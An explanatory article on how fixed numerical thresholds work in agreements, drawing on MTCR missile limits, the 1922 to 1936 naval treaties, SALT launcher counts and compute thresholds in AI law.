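# Fixed numerical thresholds in arms-control and AI governance agreements

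## What a numerical threshold is and what it consists of

A numerical threshold is a stated value at which a rule begins to apply. Many agreements that restrain competition between states, and a growing number of laws on artificial intelligence, depend on one. An example is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven industrial countries founded in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its members, now 35, are to refuse in nearly all cases to export a missile or drone that can deliver at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Other thresholds concern the tonnage of warships, the force of nuclear tests or the amount of computation used to train an AI model.

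In the early 1990s the United States and China disagreed over how the regime's two numbers applied to the M-11, a missile that China built mainly for export. China was not a member of the regime but had promised to abide by its rules. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) gives the missile's reported range as 280 kilometres with a load of 800 kilograms. Chinese officials held that the missile fell outside the regime because 280 is less than 300. American officials answered that it fell inside because it would fly farther than 300 kilometres with only 500 kilograms on board. The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 and again in August 1993, both times over transfers to Pakistan. According to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), the second round cut the sanctioned entities off for two years from new US export licences and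 government contracts for items on the regime's control list. In October 1994 the United States agreed to lift those sanctions. The two numbers stayed the same, but China accepted that what matters is a missile's "inherent capability", meaning whether it could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever its maker advertises.

### Four kinds of number

A ceiling is a number that a party may not exceed. South Korea agreed in 1979 to develop only missiles with ranges below 180 kilometres, a limit that Washington later let it raise to 300 and then to 800, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. A ratio limit is a ceiling that fixes one party's holdings relative to another's. The naval treaty of 1922, for example, set American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage at 5:5:3. Unlike South Korea's 180-kilometre limit, which did not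 depend on what its neighbours built, Japan's 3 had meaning only in relation to the other parties' numbers.

Some numerical thresholds do not prohibit anything. A trigger is a number that, once crossed, brings duties such as reporting or testing. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations used in training, and a developer who passes it takes on extra obligations but may continue. A definitional cut-off determines whether an item counts as the regulated thing at all. The MTCR uses a pair of these, one for range and one for payload. A missile that meets both belongs to Category I, for which the guidelines prescribe a "strong presumption to deny" export. A missile that reaches 300 kilometres only with a lighter load belongs to Category II, and it can be exported only if the exporting government weighs the case and issues a licence.

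The kind of threshold a number sets depends on the rule attached to it. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime use a range of 300 km and a payload of 500 kg to sort missiles into categories. In 1994 China promised not to export any ground-to-ground missile above the same threshold, which made it close to a ceiling on what China could sell. The State Department pointed out that this promise went further than the regime's presumption of denial.

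The M-11 also shows why a cut-off with two numbers is harder to apply than it looks. A rocket of a given design burns a given amount of propellant, so the less it carries, the faster it is moving when the engine stops. Over short distances, and leaving air resistance aside, range grows with the square of that speed. A missile that flies 280 kilometres therefore needs only about 3.5 per cent more speed to fly 300, which it can easily gain by carrying 300 kilograms less. Under the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), governments are to take account of the ability to trade range against payload, and to measure range with full tanks, on the trajectory that carries the missile farthest, ignoring any operational restriction.

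### The parts of a threshold

Any threshold has five parts, and the value is only one of them.

| Part | What it settles | In the MTCR |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of account | What the number counts | Kilometres of range, kilograms of payload |
| Value | How many | 300 and 500 |
| Counting rule | How a real object turns into counted units | Greatest possible range; whatever the vehicle can carry that does not keep it flying |
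| Means of checking | How others learn whether a party has complied | None for the regime as a whole; members consult in pairs |
| Revision rule | How the number can change | Consensus of all members |

Changing any of the other four alters the obligation even if the value stays the same. The unit of account is one example. Category I counts both kilograms and kilometres, and the BrahMos, a cruise missile that India and Russia developed jointly, stays out of it because its warhead weighs 300 kilograms, as CSIS's *Extended Range BrahMos Cruise Missile Test Launched* records. Category II counts only kilometres, so the BrahMos can exceed its threshold of 300. Russia belonged to the regime and India did not, so the partners held the missile to 290 kilometres. India joined in 2016, and by March 2017 it had shown a range of more than 400 kilometres. Naval News' *Indian Navy Tests BrahMos Missile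 With ‘Enhanced Range’ of 900 km* attributes the gain to changes that included new software and smaller propulsion components. If such modest changes could add a third to the range, the earlier version's inherent capability was arguably never far below the threshold.

China and the United States settled the rule for counting a missile's payload in 1994, and it is more detailed than their dispute required. If a ballistic missile's warhead section separates in flight, the whole re-entry vehicle counts as payload. If the section stays attached, only the munition, its fuzing and the fittings that can be removed without weakening the structure count. Two missiles with equally heavy noses can therefore have different payloads.

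American policy on drones is a larger case, in which the treatment of the MQ-9 Reaper changed but its range and payload did not. The annex lists reconnaissance drones beside cruise missiles, and big military drones such as the Reaper meet both the range and payload thresholds. In July 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, the United States began to treat selected Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as if they were Category II. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* concludes that the presumption of denial no longer applies to these drones. Reuters (2025) reported that the change opened the way to a sale of more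 than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia.

The 1994 counting rule closed a loophole but made compliance harder for an outsider to confirm. Foreign radar can track a test flight and measure how far a missile went. Working out how far it could have gone with a different load requires estimating its engine, structure and fuel, and two intelligence services may reach different answers.

The regime's annex changes only when all 35 members agree. By contrast, American export law separates lightly controlled drones from more strictly controlled ones by how long they can stay in the air, and the Commerce Department can change that cut-off by its own rule. Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* reports that the department raised it from 30 minutes to three hours in August 2026, while keeping the 300-kilometre and 500-kilogram thresholds for missile-related controls. A manufacturer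 planning ten years ahead therefore has less reason to rely on the flight-time cut-off than on the annex's numbers. The drone policy also shows a way around a strict revision rule, since a member that cannot get all 35 governments to change a number can interpret it differently at home.

### Operations and powers of ten

Rules on AI also need a unit of measurement, and the most common is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal settings so that its output fits the training data better. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. FLOP/s instead measures speed, as the number of operations a chip performs each second.

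People write these totals as powers of ten because they are too long to write out. The raised number gives the number of zeros: 10^3 is 1,000, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The two figures that recur in AI law are 10^25 and 10^26, and the second is ten times the first. A chip running at a steady 10^15 FLOP/s would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

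Most of the numbers in arms control and AI governance are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for the danger that the parties care about. The number of operations (FLOP) stands in for what a trained model may be able to do, much as 500 kilograms stands in for a nuclear warhead. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, name the number of a system's users as another possible basis for a threshold.

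### Why rivals might want a number

The prisoner's dilemma helps explain why rivals seek mutual limits and why they find them hard to keep. Each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Suppose two states each choose whether to build a weapon. If both refrain, each gets 3 points, and if both build, each gets 1. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Building earns a state one more point in either case (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both build and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. If they face the same choice every year, both may refrain, because each can respond to the other's building by building too, and the loss of 3 points in each future year may outweigh the one-time gain from building alone.

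A security dilemma can arise even when neither state wants an advantage. One state buys weapons only to defend itself. Its neighbour can see the weapons but not the intentions behind them, so it arms too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up spending more without being any safer.

In both situations, restraint depends on each side being able to tell what the other is doing. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre treat reciprocity, the expectation that an opponent will answer a violation in kind, as the main reason states comply. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. If so, the parties need to agree on what counts as a violation. Otherwise, one side may retaliate against something its rival thought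 was permitted, and the rival will see the retaliation as the first violation.

Lawyers distinguish between a rule, whose content is fixed in advance (drive at no more than 50 kilometres an hour), and a standard, which somebody has to apply to the case afterwards (drive safely). "Sufficient", "defensive" and "safe" are standards. Within a country, a court can decide what they require. Rival states seldom have a court that both accept, so each would judge its own conduct and the other's, with an interest in the result. A number leaves them less to argue about. In August 1993 an official defended the Chinese deliveries to Pakistan by arguing, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), that the missiles were small ones that the regime did not cover. That claim has a right answer, which a claim that the deliveries were moderate hardly would. States outside an agreement can also use its number.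 In November 2000 China's foreign ministry, still outside the regime, used the same 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres to explain which missiles it would not help others to develop, in a statement printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000).

China accepted the principle of inherent capability in 1994, but Wolfsthal notes that its officials never admitted that the principle covered the M-11. He traces the dispute to a disagreement about which weapons were dangerous. A better counting rule could not have settled that disagreement. The United States feared missiles, while China worried more about advanced aircraft, which the regime exempts, and especially about the 150 F-16 fighters that Washington had decided to sell to Taiwan. Wolfsthal thinks the M-11 transfer may have been a response to that sale.

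A fixed number can also fit some cases poorly. The MTCR's founders took 500 kilograms to be the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead. Explanations for the 300-kilometre range differ. Wolfsthal says the founders modelled it on the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile, while the Arms Control Association says they believed it to be the shortest distance for a strategic strike. Either way, the figures suited nuclear weapons. Chemical and biological warheads can be much lighter and, as Ozga (1994) observed, fit on small rockets well below both thresholds. So from January 1993 the members supplemented the numerical rule with a standard, a strong presumption against exporting any missile, listed or not, that the exporting government judges to be meant for such weapons. The Arms Control Association calls this assessment more difficult and subjective than the old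 one, which seems right, but it covers weapons that the numbers had missed.

Standards sometimes work well without a numerical threshold. The international ban on blinding lasers applies to weapons designed to blind, whatever their power, and Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success so far. But they also argue that arms control works most often for weapons of no great military value, and blinding lasers may be one example. Bommasani and colleagues call AI thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating the value.

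### Who is bound, and by what

Numerical thresholds appear in four kinds of instrument. A treaty, such as the New START agreement on American and Russian nuclear weapons, binds states under international law, and a party that wants a different number has to negotiate one or withdraw. An export-control arrangement is looser, and the MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding without legally binding obligations. Its guidelines leave each export decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the government concerned (MTCR, 2017), which is why the United States could reclassify its drones without anyone's consent.

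Domestic law binds people and firms within a country's jurisdiction, with penalties, and the legislature or agency that made it can change it alone. It can also help enforce an international arrangement that has no penalties of its own, such as the MTCR. The sanctions over the M-11 came from an American statute. Lamberth and Scharre argue that an agreement's legal status makes little difference to its success, and they cite the MTCR as an informal agreement that worked. The Arms Control Association reports that observers credit the MTCR with slowing or stopping several missile programmes, including the Condor II of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq, though Iran, North Korea and Pakistan continued theirs. It is hard to say how much of that record is due to the informal agreement and how much to the American law behind it.

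Company commitments are the fourth type. An AI developer may announce that it will add safeguards, or stop, when a model reaches a stated level. The company chooses the number, usually measures the model itself, and can change the commitment. Unless a statute or contract incorporates the commitment, outsiders who object can do little more than complain publicly.

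## Ceilings and ratios in the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Between 1922 and 1936 the leading naval powers signed several agreements that limited warships by weight, gun size and, for some classes, number. The first was the Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922 by the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It dealt mainly with capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the heaviest guns and that most admirals still expected to decide a war at sea.

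In 1921 the three largest navies had building programmes that their governments could hardly afford. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that Japan's naval budget grew from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of national spending, and that British output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921 alone. The United States could best afford a naval race, but Congress had voted overwhelmingly for a conference to cut naval spending.

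### Stopping at existing strength

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing a plan that named the ships to be scrapped. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he argued that the powers had to end naval competition because nobody could regulate it while it continued. Under his plan, the three largest navies would abandon every capital ship they were building or planning, scrap some older ones and start no new ones for ten years. Each navy's share would be based on its existing strength. Capital-ship tonnage would be used to measure the strength of the whole navy, and smaller warships would be allotted in proportion.

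The Tampa Times put the number of ships to be destroyed at 66, totaling 1,878,043 tons. The Spectator (1921) reported that the plan left Britain 22 capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10. When building resumed, Britain and the United States could each reach a total of 500,000 tons, and Japan 300,000.

By starting from existing strength, the delegates avoided an argument about how large a navy each country needed, which they could hardly have settled. They argued instead about how to measure existing strength. Hughes counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work already done on them, which favoured the United States because it had fifteen under construction. By his count, Japan had 60 per cent of American strength, but Japan's naval staff wanted a ratio of 70 per cent.

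The ten points mattered because Japanese naval planners used a rule of thumb that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be 50 percent stronger than the defender, according to David Evans and Mark Peattie's history of the Japanese navy, *Kaigun* (1997). The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of the Japanese fleet at 10:7, just short of that margin, and 1.67 times its size at 10:6, well above it.

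The American delegation knew how far Japan would compromise because a code-breaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegates. Yardley later published some of them in *The American Black Chamber* (1931). In one, dated 28 November, Tokyo told Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, to fall back on 10:6.5 and then, if he had to, on 10:6, while seeking a freeze on defences in the Pacific. Hughes held out for 60 per cent and got it. The telegrams must have made it easier to wait, but it is less certain that they changed the result, because Katō already thought that Japan could not afford to keep building at that pace.

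In return Japan got its freeze under Article XIX, which barred the United States from building new bases or fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain from building them in Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same rule for Formosa and several island groups. According to an essay in The National Interest, Hughes readily gave up the right to build because he believed Congress would never pay for major bases there in peacetime. The exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite the lower ratio, according to the same essay. That seems right, since the 60 per cent ratio applied only to ships, and a fleet without a nearby dockyard cannot fight at full strength.

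The totals then rose because of one battleship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed her for scrapping as an unfinished ship, but Japanese newspapers insisted that she was already in commission, according to a November 1921 cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Japan kept her. To balance her, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain obtained the right to build two new ones. The final totals were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan. All three were exactly 5 per cent above Hughes's figures, so the 5:5:3 ratio did not change.

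The main limits, from the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), were these:

| Class | United States and Britain, each | Japan | France and Italy, each | Largest ship | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons | 175,000 tons | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 tons | 81,000 tons | 60,000 tons | 27,000 tons, with an exception for two ships | 8 inches |
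| Other warships | No total | No total | No total | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |

The capital-ship totals applied to replacement ships, so the fleets did not match the ratio at once. The United States could keep 525,850 tons of existing ships, Britain 558,950 and Japan 301,320, a ratio of about 5:5.3:2.9. Britain kept the *Hood*, a battlecruiser of 41,200 tons, because the 35,000-ton ceiling applied only to new ships.

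### What counted as a ton

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. That weight changes by thousands of tons as the ship takes on fuel and stores, and each navy had its own convention for stating it. The delegates therefore defined a common measure, standard displacement, as the weight in tons of 2,240 pounds of a ship fully manned and ready for sea, with all its ammunition, provisions and fresh water for the crew, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers.

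The obvious alternative was to count some fraction of the fuel, but the United States objected, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history. American ships had to cross the Pacific, and the fuel they needed for the distance would have used up part of their tonnage limit. Because fuel was left out, designers could add range with almost no increase in treaty tonnage beyond the extra hull needed to hold the oil, while guns, armour and engines counted in full.

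Designers reduced the weight that counted toward the limits, and some governments interpreted the wording in ways that allowed larger ships. Under Article IX, a party could convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. A separate rule let a navy add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when it rebuilt a ship it had retained. The United States applied this second rule to its two conversions, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, bringing the limit for each to 36,000 tons. The rule refers to existing ships, so it does not clearly cover a carrier made from an unfinished hull.

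Each party told the others the standard displacement, length, beam and draught (how deep it sat in the water) of a new capital ship or carrier, but there was no inspection. The other parties could roughly check the displacement from the measurements. Multiplying length, beam and draught gives the volume of a box around the underwater hull. A naval architect can estimate how much of the box the hull fills, then convert that volume to weight at 35 cubic feet of seawater per ton. But the estimate of fullness has a margin of error of several per cent, and a government willing to misstate the weight could misstate the draught as well.

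Some cruisers came out well under the treaty's 10,000-ton limit and others well over it. The *Pensacola*, the first American cruiser built to the treaty, was some 900 tons under because her designers were so anxious not to exceed the limit. Italy's *Zara* class was more than 1,000 tons over, but British officers got firm evidence of that only in 1936, when one of the class, the *Gorizia*, had to dock at Gibraltar for repairs.

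### Why cruisers grew to 10,000 tons

Hughes had wanted the ratio to cover smaller warships too, but France refused. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, the French delegation had asked for 350,000 tons of capital ships, and concessions on cruisers and submarines helped persuade it to accept half that. Cruisers were fast ships, smaller than battleships, that scouted for the fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping. Navies could build any number of them, but none could exceed 10,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 8 inches.

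The same two numbers also defined a capital ship. A new warship of 10,001 tons would have counted against the capital-ship total, and nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years. It therefore made no sense to build ships between 10,000 and 35,000 tons. Few cruisers had been close to the 10,000-ton limit. Britain's *Hawkins* class, at just under 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, was the main reason for setting the limit so high.

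After 1922 nearly every navy built cruisers up to the treaty limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, because a 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns could expect to meet such a ship and would probably lose. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* describes the resulting competition in "treaty cruisers" and in long-range submarines, which France and Japan used to make up for their smaller allowance of capital ships. This is called channelling: competition moves from what an agreement limits to what it leaves free. The per-ship ceiling made the competition more expensive, because every navy could predict from it what its rivals' next cruiser would look like.

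The 10,000-ton limit on cruisers hurt Britain most, although it was based on Britain's own ships. According to the naval history site Weapons and Warfare, Britain wanted about 70 cruisers to police the empire's sea routes and could not afford that many at the maximum size. Seventy such ships would total 700,000 tons, a third more than Britain's entire allowance for capital ships.

The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in 1927 to limit total cruiser tonnage, which the 1922 Washington treaty had left uncapped. France and Italy stayed away. Britain proposed to restrict the number of 8-inch cruisers while allowing itself many smaller ones. The Americans had few overseas bases, so they wanted large ships with long range. They proposed a limit of 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers for each of the two countries, which each could use for 10,000-ton ships. Both governments accepted parity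 in principle but could not agree on a unit for measuring it, because a ton of small cruisers was more useful to Britain than to the United States. The conference ended without a treaty, and in 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more heavy cruisers.

### The London totals of 1930

Naval Gazing (2019) attributes the success of the next conference, in London, to a shared determination not to repeat Geneva and to the collapse of the world economy. The delegates extended the pause in building battleships to the end of 1936. They also split cruisers into two classes by gun size, with the line at 6.1 inches, and gave each class its own total. The limits for the three largest navies, from the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, were as follows, with Japan's share worked out from them:

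| Class | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 tons (18 ships) | 146,800 tons (15 ships) | 108,400 tons (12 ships) | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 100% |

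The British and Americans solved their problem in Article 18, which let the United States build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers. If it did so for all three, it would have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 188,998 tons of light ones, a total of 338,998 tons. Britain's heavy and light cruiser totals added up to 339,000 tons. This exchange rate let the two governments claim parity with fleets of different make-up.

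Japan's delegate, Wakatsuki Reijirō, had gone to London seeking 70 per cent of American tonnage, as Time reported. Japan obtained 367,050 tons against 526,200 across the four limited classes, or 69.8 per cent, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, which its admirals cared about most. The Americans softened this by agreeing to a construction timetable. They would have only fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935, and could not complete the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938, after the treaty expired. Japan's twelve heavy cruisers came to 72 per cent of the fifteen American ships by weight. Washington could therefore cite a ratio of 10:6, although the ratio in service would be about 10:7 until the next negotiation. This did not satisfy the Japanese naval staff, who saw that Japan's share would fall to 60 per cent once the last three American ships were completed.

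Navies designed ships around the new dividing line. Japan gave the *Mogami* class fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which made the ships light cruisers, and declared them at 8,500 tons, well below their real weight. Their gun mountings could be replaced with 8-inch ones, and Japan made that change once the treaties had lapsed. The United States answered with the *Brooklyn* class, whose ships displaced about 10,000 tons but were still legally light cruisers because their fifteen guns were 6-inch.

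The treaty totals were meant to restrain rivals, but in the United States they also became a target to build up to and an argument in Congress for more ships. The U.S. navy was below several of the totals in 1930. According to a U.S. Senate document, the Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 authorised construction "up to the full limit provided by the naval-limitation treaties".

### From ratios to ships without ratios

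A party could leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice, and its departure would end the treaty for all parties. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. At the London conference that opened a year later, it asked for an equal upper limit for all the major navies. The others refused, and Japan left the conference on 15 January 1936.

In June 1935 Britain separately agreed that Germany could build a fleet of up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 had limited Germany to six battleships and banned it from having submarines. The new agreement allowed it submarines up to 45 per cent of the British total, and in some circumstances up to parity. Britain wanted a firm limit in place before the German programme grew large. But any addition to the British fleet raised the German allowance, and the German navy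 was so small that the 35 per cent limit did not constrain it for years. Britain also signed without France, whose security depended on the Versailles limits. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, before his surface fleet had come near the ceiling.

The United States, Britain and France signed the last of the treaties in London in March 1936. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains no ratios or limits on total tonnage. The parties kept ceilings on individual ships and promised to tell one another about each new ship at least four months before laying its keel. They also widened the gap between cruisers and battleships by banning new capital ships between 10,000 and 17,500 tons until 1943, apparently to prevent another race in a class just above the cruiser limit.

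The 1936 treaty kept the 35,000-ton ceiling for battleships. Britain had long argued for 25,000 tons, according to Time, but gave up once Italy was building two ships of 35,000 tons and France was planning two more. The treaty lowered the ceiling on guns to 14 inches, on condition that every party to the Washington treaty accept it by 1 April 1937. If any refused, the limit would return to 16 inches. Japan declined on 27 March, as Anthony Eden told Parliament (Hansard, 1937), and the limit went back up. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships and kept them. The United States, which had waited, switched to 16-inch guns.

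The 1930 treaty had an escalator clause, which let a party exceed its limits if shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty threatened that party. The party could announce the increase it needed and make it, and the other two could then add in proportion. Britain used the clause in 1936 in response to German shipbuilding, and some of the resulting increases were small. When Britain kept five old light cruisers, Japan responded by keeping one, the 3,120-ton *Tsushima* (Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*).

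The 1936 clause, Article 25, applied when a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits. A party that wanted to depart from the limits in response had to say how far and then consult the others for three months. By early 1938 there were reports that Japan was building ships far above 35,000 tons, and Hansard (1938) records a member of Parliament asking about ships of 43,000 tons. The three treaty powers asked Japan for its plans in February, and it refused. *Navy Strength*, in Papers Past, reported that Japanese naval circles explained the refusal by saying a country with the weaker navy could not do without secrecy.

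The treaty powers suspected that Japan was building an oversized ship, but the clause required more than suspicion. On 8 March, Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, admitted to his embassy in London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). He based the American case on Japan's refusal to disclose its programme. The United States and Britain invoked the clause around the end of that month, while France said that it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher.

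Hull at first wanted no new ceiling. Britain pressed for one, and in May the Americans offered 45,000 tons. Hull explained in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* that this figure came from a study of American needs and was the lowest the United States would accept. If the others refused it, each power would be free to build as it liked. The three governments signed at 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that this was higher than Britain had wanted and that Britain would stay at 40,000 for the present (Hansard (1938)). Germany accepted the new ceiling the same day, with its 35 per cent ratio unchanged. The Soviet Union followed in July, according to the Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938), and Italy in December.

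The suspicion about Japan was correct, but the estimate was much too low. Japan had laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, at about 64,000 tons and with 18-inch guns. Germany's *Bismarck* was officially 35,000 tons but actually closer to 42,000. By March 1939 Roosevelt had approved two battleships of exactly 45,000 tons (*Reply to Japan*, Papers Past). Britain suspended the treaty on 3 September 1939, the day it went to war.

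### How historians judge the treaties

The first argument in the agreement's favour is that it saved money. Takahashi Korekiyo, Japan's prime minister during the conference, told his parliament that it would let Japan cut military spending and keep a small surplus. The National Interest makes much the same case for Britain, where Lloyd George feared that a race with the United States would be expensive and end in war. The three navies did scrap or cancel most of the ships on Hughes's list, and the competition in cruisers that followed was far cheaper than the one it replaced. Some of the savings would probably have come anyway, since all three legislatures were tired of the expense. But governments that fear falling behind have often found the money, and President Harding had said privately that the United States would race if the others refused.

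Emily Goldman, in *Sunken Treaties* (1994), attributes the success of the 1922 ratio largely to the political settlement that accompanied it. The Washington conference also produced agreements on China and the Pacific islands and ended Britain's alliance with Japan. Later conferences failed, she argues, because they treated tonnage as a technical problem separate from that settlement. The Geneva conference of 1927 fits her account only in part, since Britain and the United States had no serious political quarrel at the time and still could not agree on cruisers.

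Robert Gordon Kaufman is harsher in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990). He argues that the treaties restrained the democracies more than Japan and helped leave the United States weak in the Pacific when the danger came. The ban on fortifications supports his argument. The tonnage limits support it less clearly, because for much of the period the United States had fewer ships than the treaties allowed. The treaties did not require Congress to stay below the limits, though they may have made Congress feel safer doing so.

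The ratios also caused resentment because they publicly allotted one country less than another. Many Japanese officers took 60 per cent as an insult as well as a military risk. Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) traces how 70 per cent became dogma within the navy. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the London treaty over the naval staff's objections. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died of the wound the next year. Over the following years, officers who had opposed the treaties replaced those who had supported them. The ratio can hardly explain the war, since Japan's army had its own reasons for expansion in China, but it gave opponents of compromise a simple number to campaign against.

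Some Japanese officers thought the critics were wrong about the ratio. Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, believed that Japan could not win a building race with America and that the ratio was "a treaty to restrict the other parties", as quoted in *Washington Naval Treaty*. Later shipbuilding supported his view. Once the limits no longer applied, Japan raised its fleet to about 70 per cent of the American one by the end of 1941. By then Congress had ordered so many ships that Japanese planners expected the figure to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944.

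## Choosing what to count in limits on strategic nuclear weapons

The naval treaties limited tonnage, which a navy could not measure on a rival's ships. When the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on long-range nuclear weapons in 1969, they wanted a unit that each could count without the other's help. They settled on the launcher, the silo that holds a land-based missile or the tube that holds one in a submarine. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, but the images could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

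### The launcher freeze of 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in May 1972. For five years, neither country could start new silos, and each could add submarine tubes only by retiring older launchers. The United States had 1,054 silos and 656 tubes, a total of 1,710. The Soviet Union had about 1,618 silos and 740 tubes, counting those under construction, a total of 2,358. The Soviet delegation would not supply figures for its own silos, so the 1,618 was an American estimate.

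Nixon's officials defended the unequal totals by pointing out that the agreement did not limit long-range bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had about 450 such bombers and the Soviet Union about 140. The United States was also well ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries its warheads on a small powered platform. After the main engines burn out, the platform adjusts its course before releasing each warhead, so that each falls on a different target. Suppose two countries have 1,000 silos each and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys about 500 silos and has nothing left. With ten per missile, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800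 in reserve. Each side then has an incentive to fire first in a crisis, and a limit on launchers does not remove that incentive.

The United States planned to put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, in 550 silos, and Poseidon missiles, with about ten each, in 496 submarine tubes. If each launcher had previously counted as one warhead, the change added 1,100 warheads on land and 4,464 at sea without any new launchers. According to the Pentagon's published counts, American strategic warheads rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to 9,200 in 1979, and Soviet ones from about 2,500 to 5,000. By the mid-1980s each country had roughly 10,000.

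Most of the American increase would have happened without the agreement. The Pentagon had chosen multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in the mid-1960s, first tested them in flight in 1968 and had Minuteman IIIs in silos by 1970. Soviet designers were also working on MIRVs before 1972. The negotiators failed to stop either program. In 1970 Washington proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspections, which Moscow would not accept. Moscow proposed a ban on producing and deploying them that still allowed testing. This could have let it catch up with the Americans, who had no way to check its factories. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs while there was time.

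The freeze probably had more effect on the Soviet force. Since Moscow could not dig new silos, it could strengthen its land-based force only by putting better missiles in the old ones. The agreement allowed silo dimensions to increase by 10 to 15 per cent. In many silos, Moscow replaced the SS-11, which usually carried one warhead, with the much larger SS-19, which carried six. This is the same kind of channelling that produced the treaty cruisers, though nobody can say how many SS-19s Moscow would have built without a limit.

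### Equal totals at Vladivostok

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who distrusted the agreement, objected to its unequal totals and persuaded Congress to ask that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Before Gerald Ford met Brezhnev near Vladivostok in November 1974, the two governments had been discussing a trade in which Moscow would get a higher total and Washington more missiles with MIRVs. Ford chose equal numbers, which he could defend at home. Each country could have 2,400 delivery vehicles, which now included heavy bombers as well as missile launchers, and 1,320 of them could be missiles with MIRVs.

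Each side dropped a demand about what should count in order to agree on a total. The Soviet Union stopped insisting that the total include American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. The United States stopped demanding cuts in the largest Soviet missiles, which had no American equivalent.

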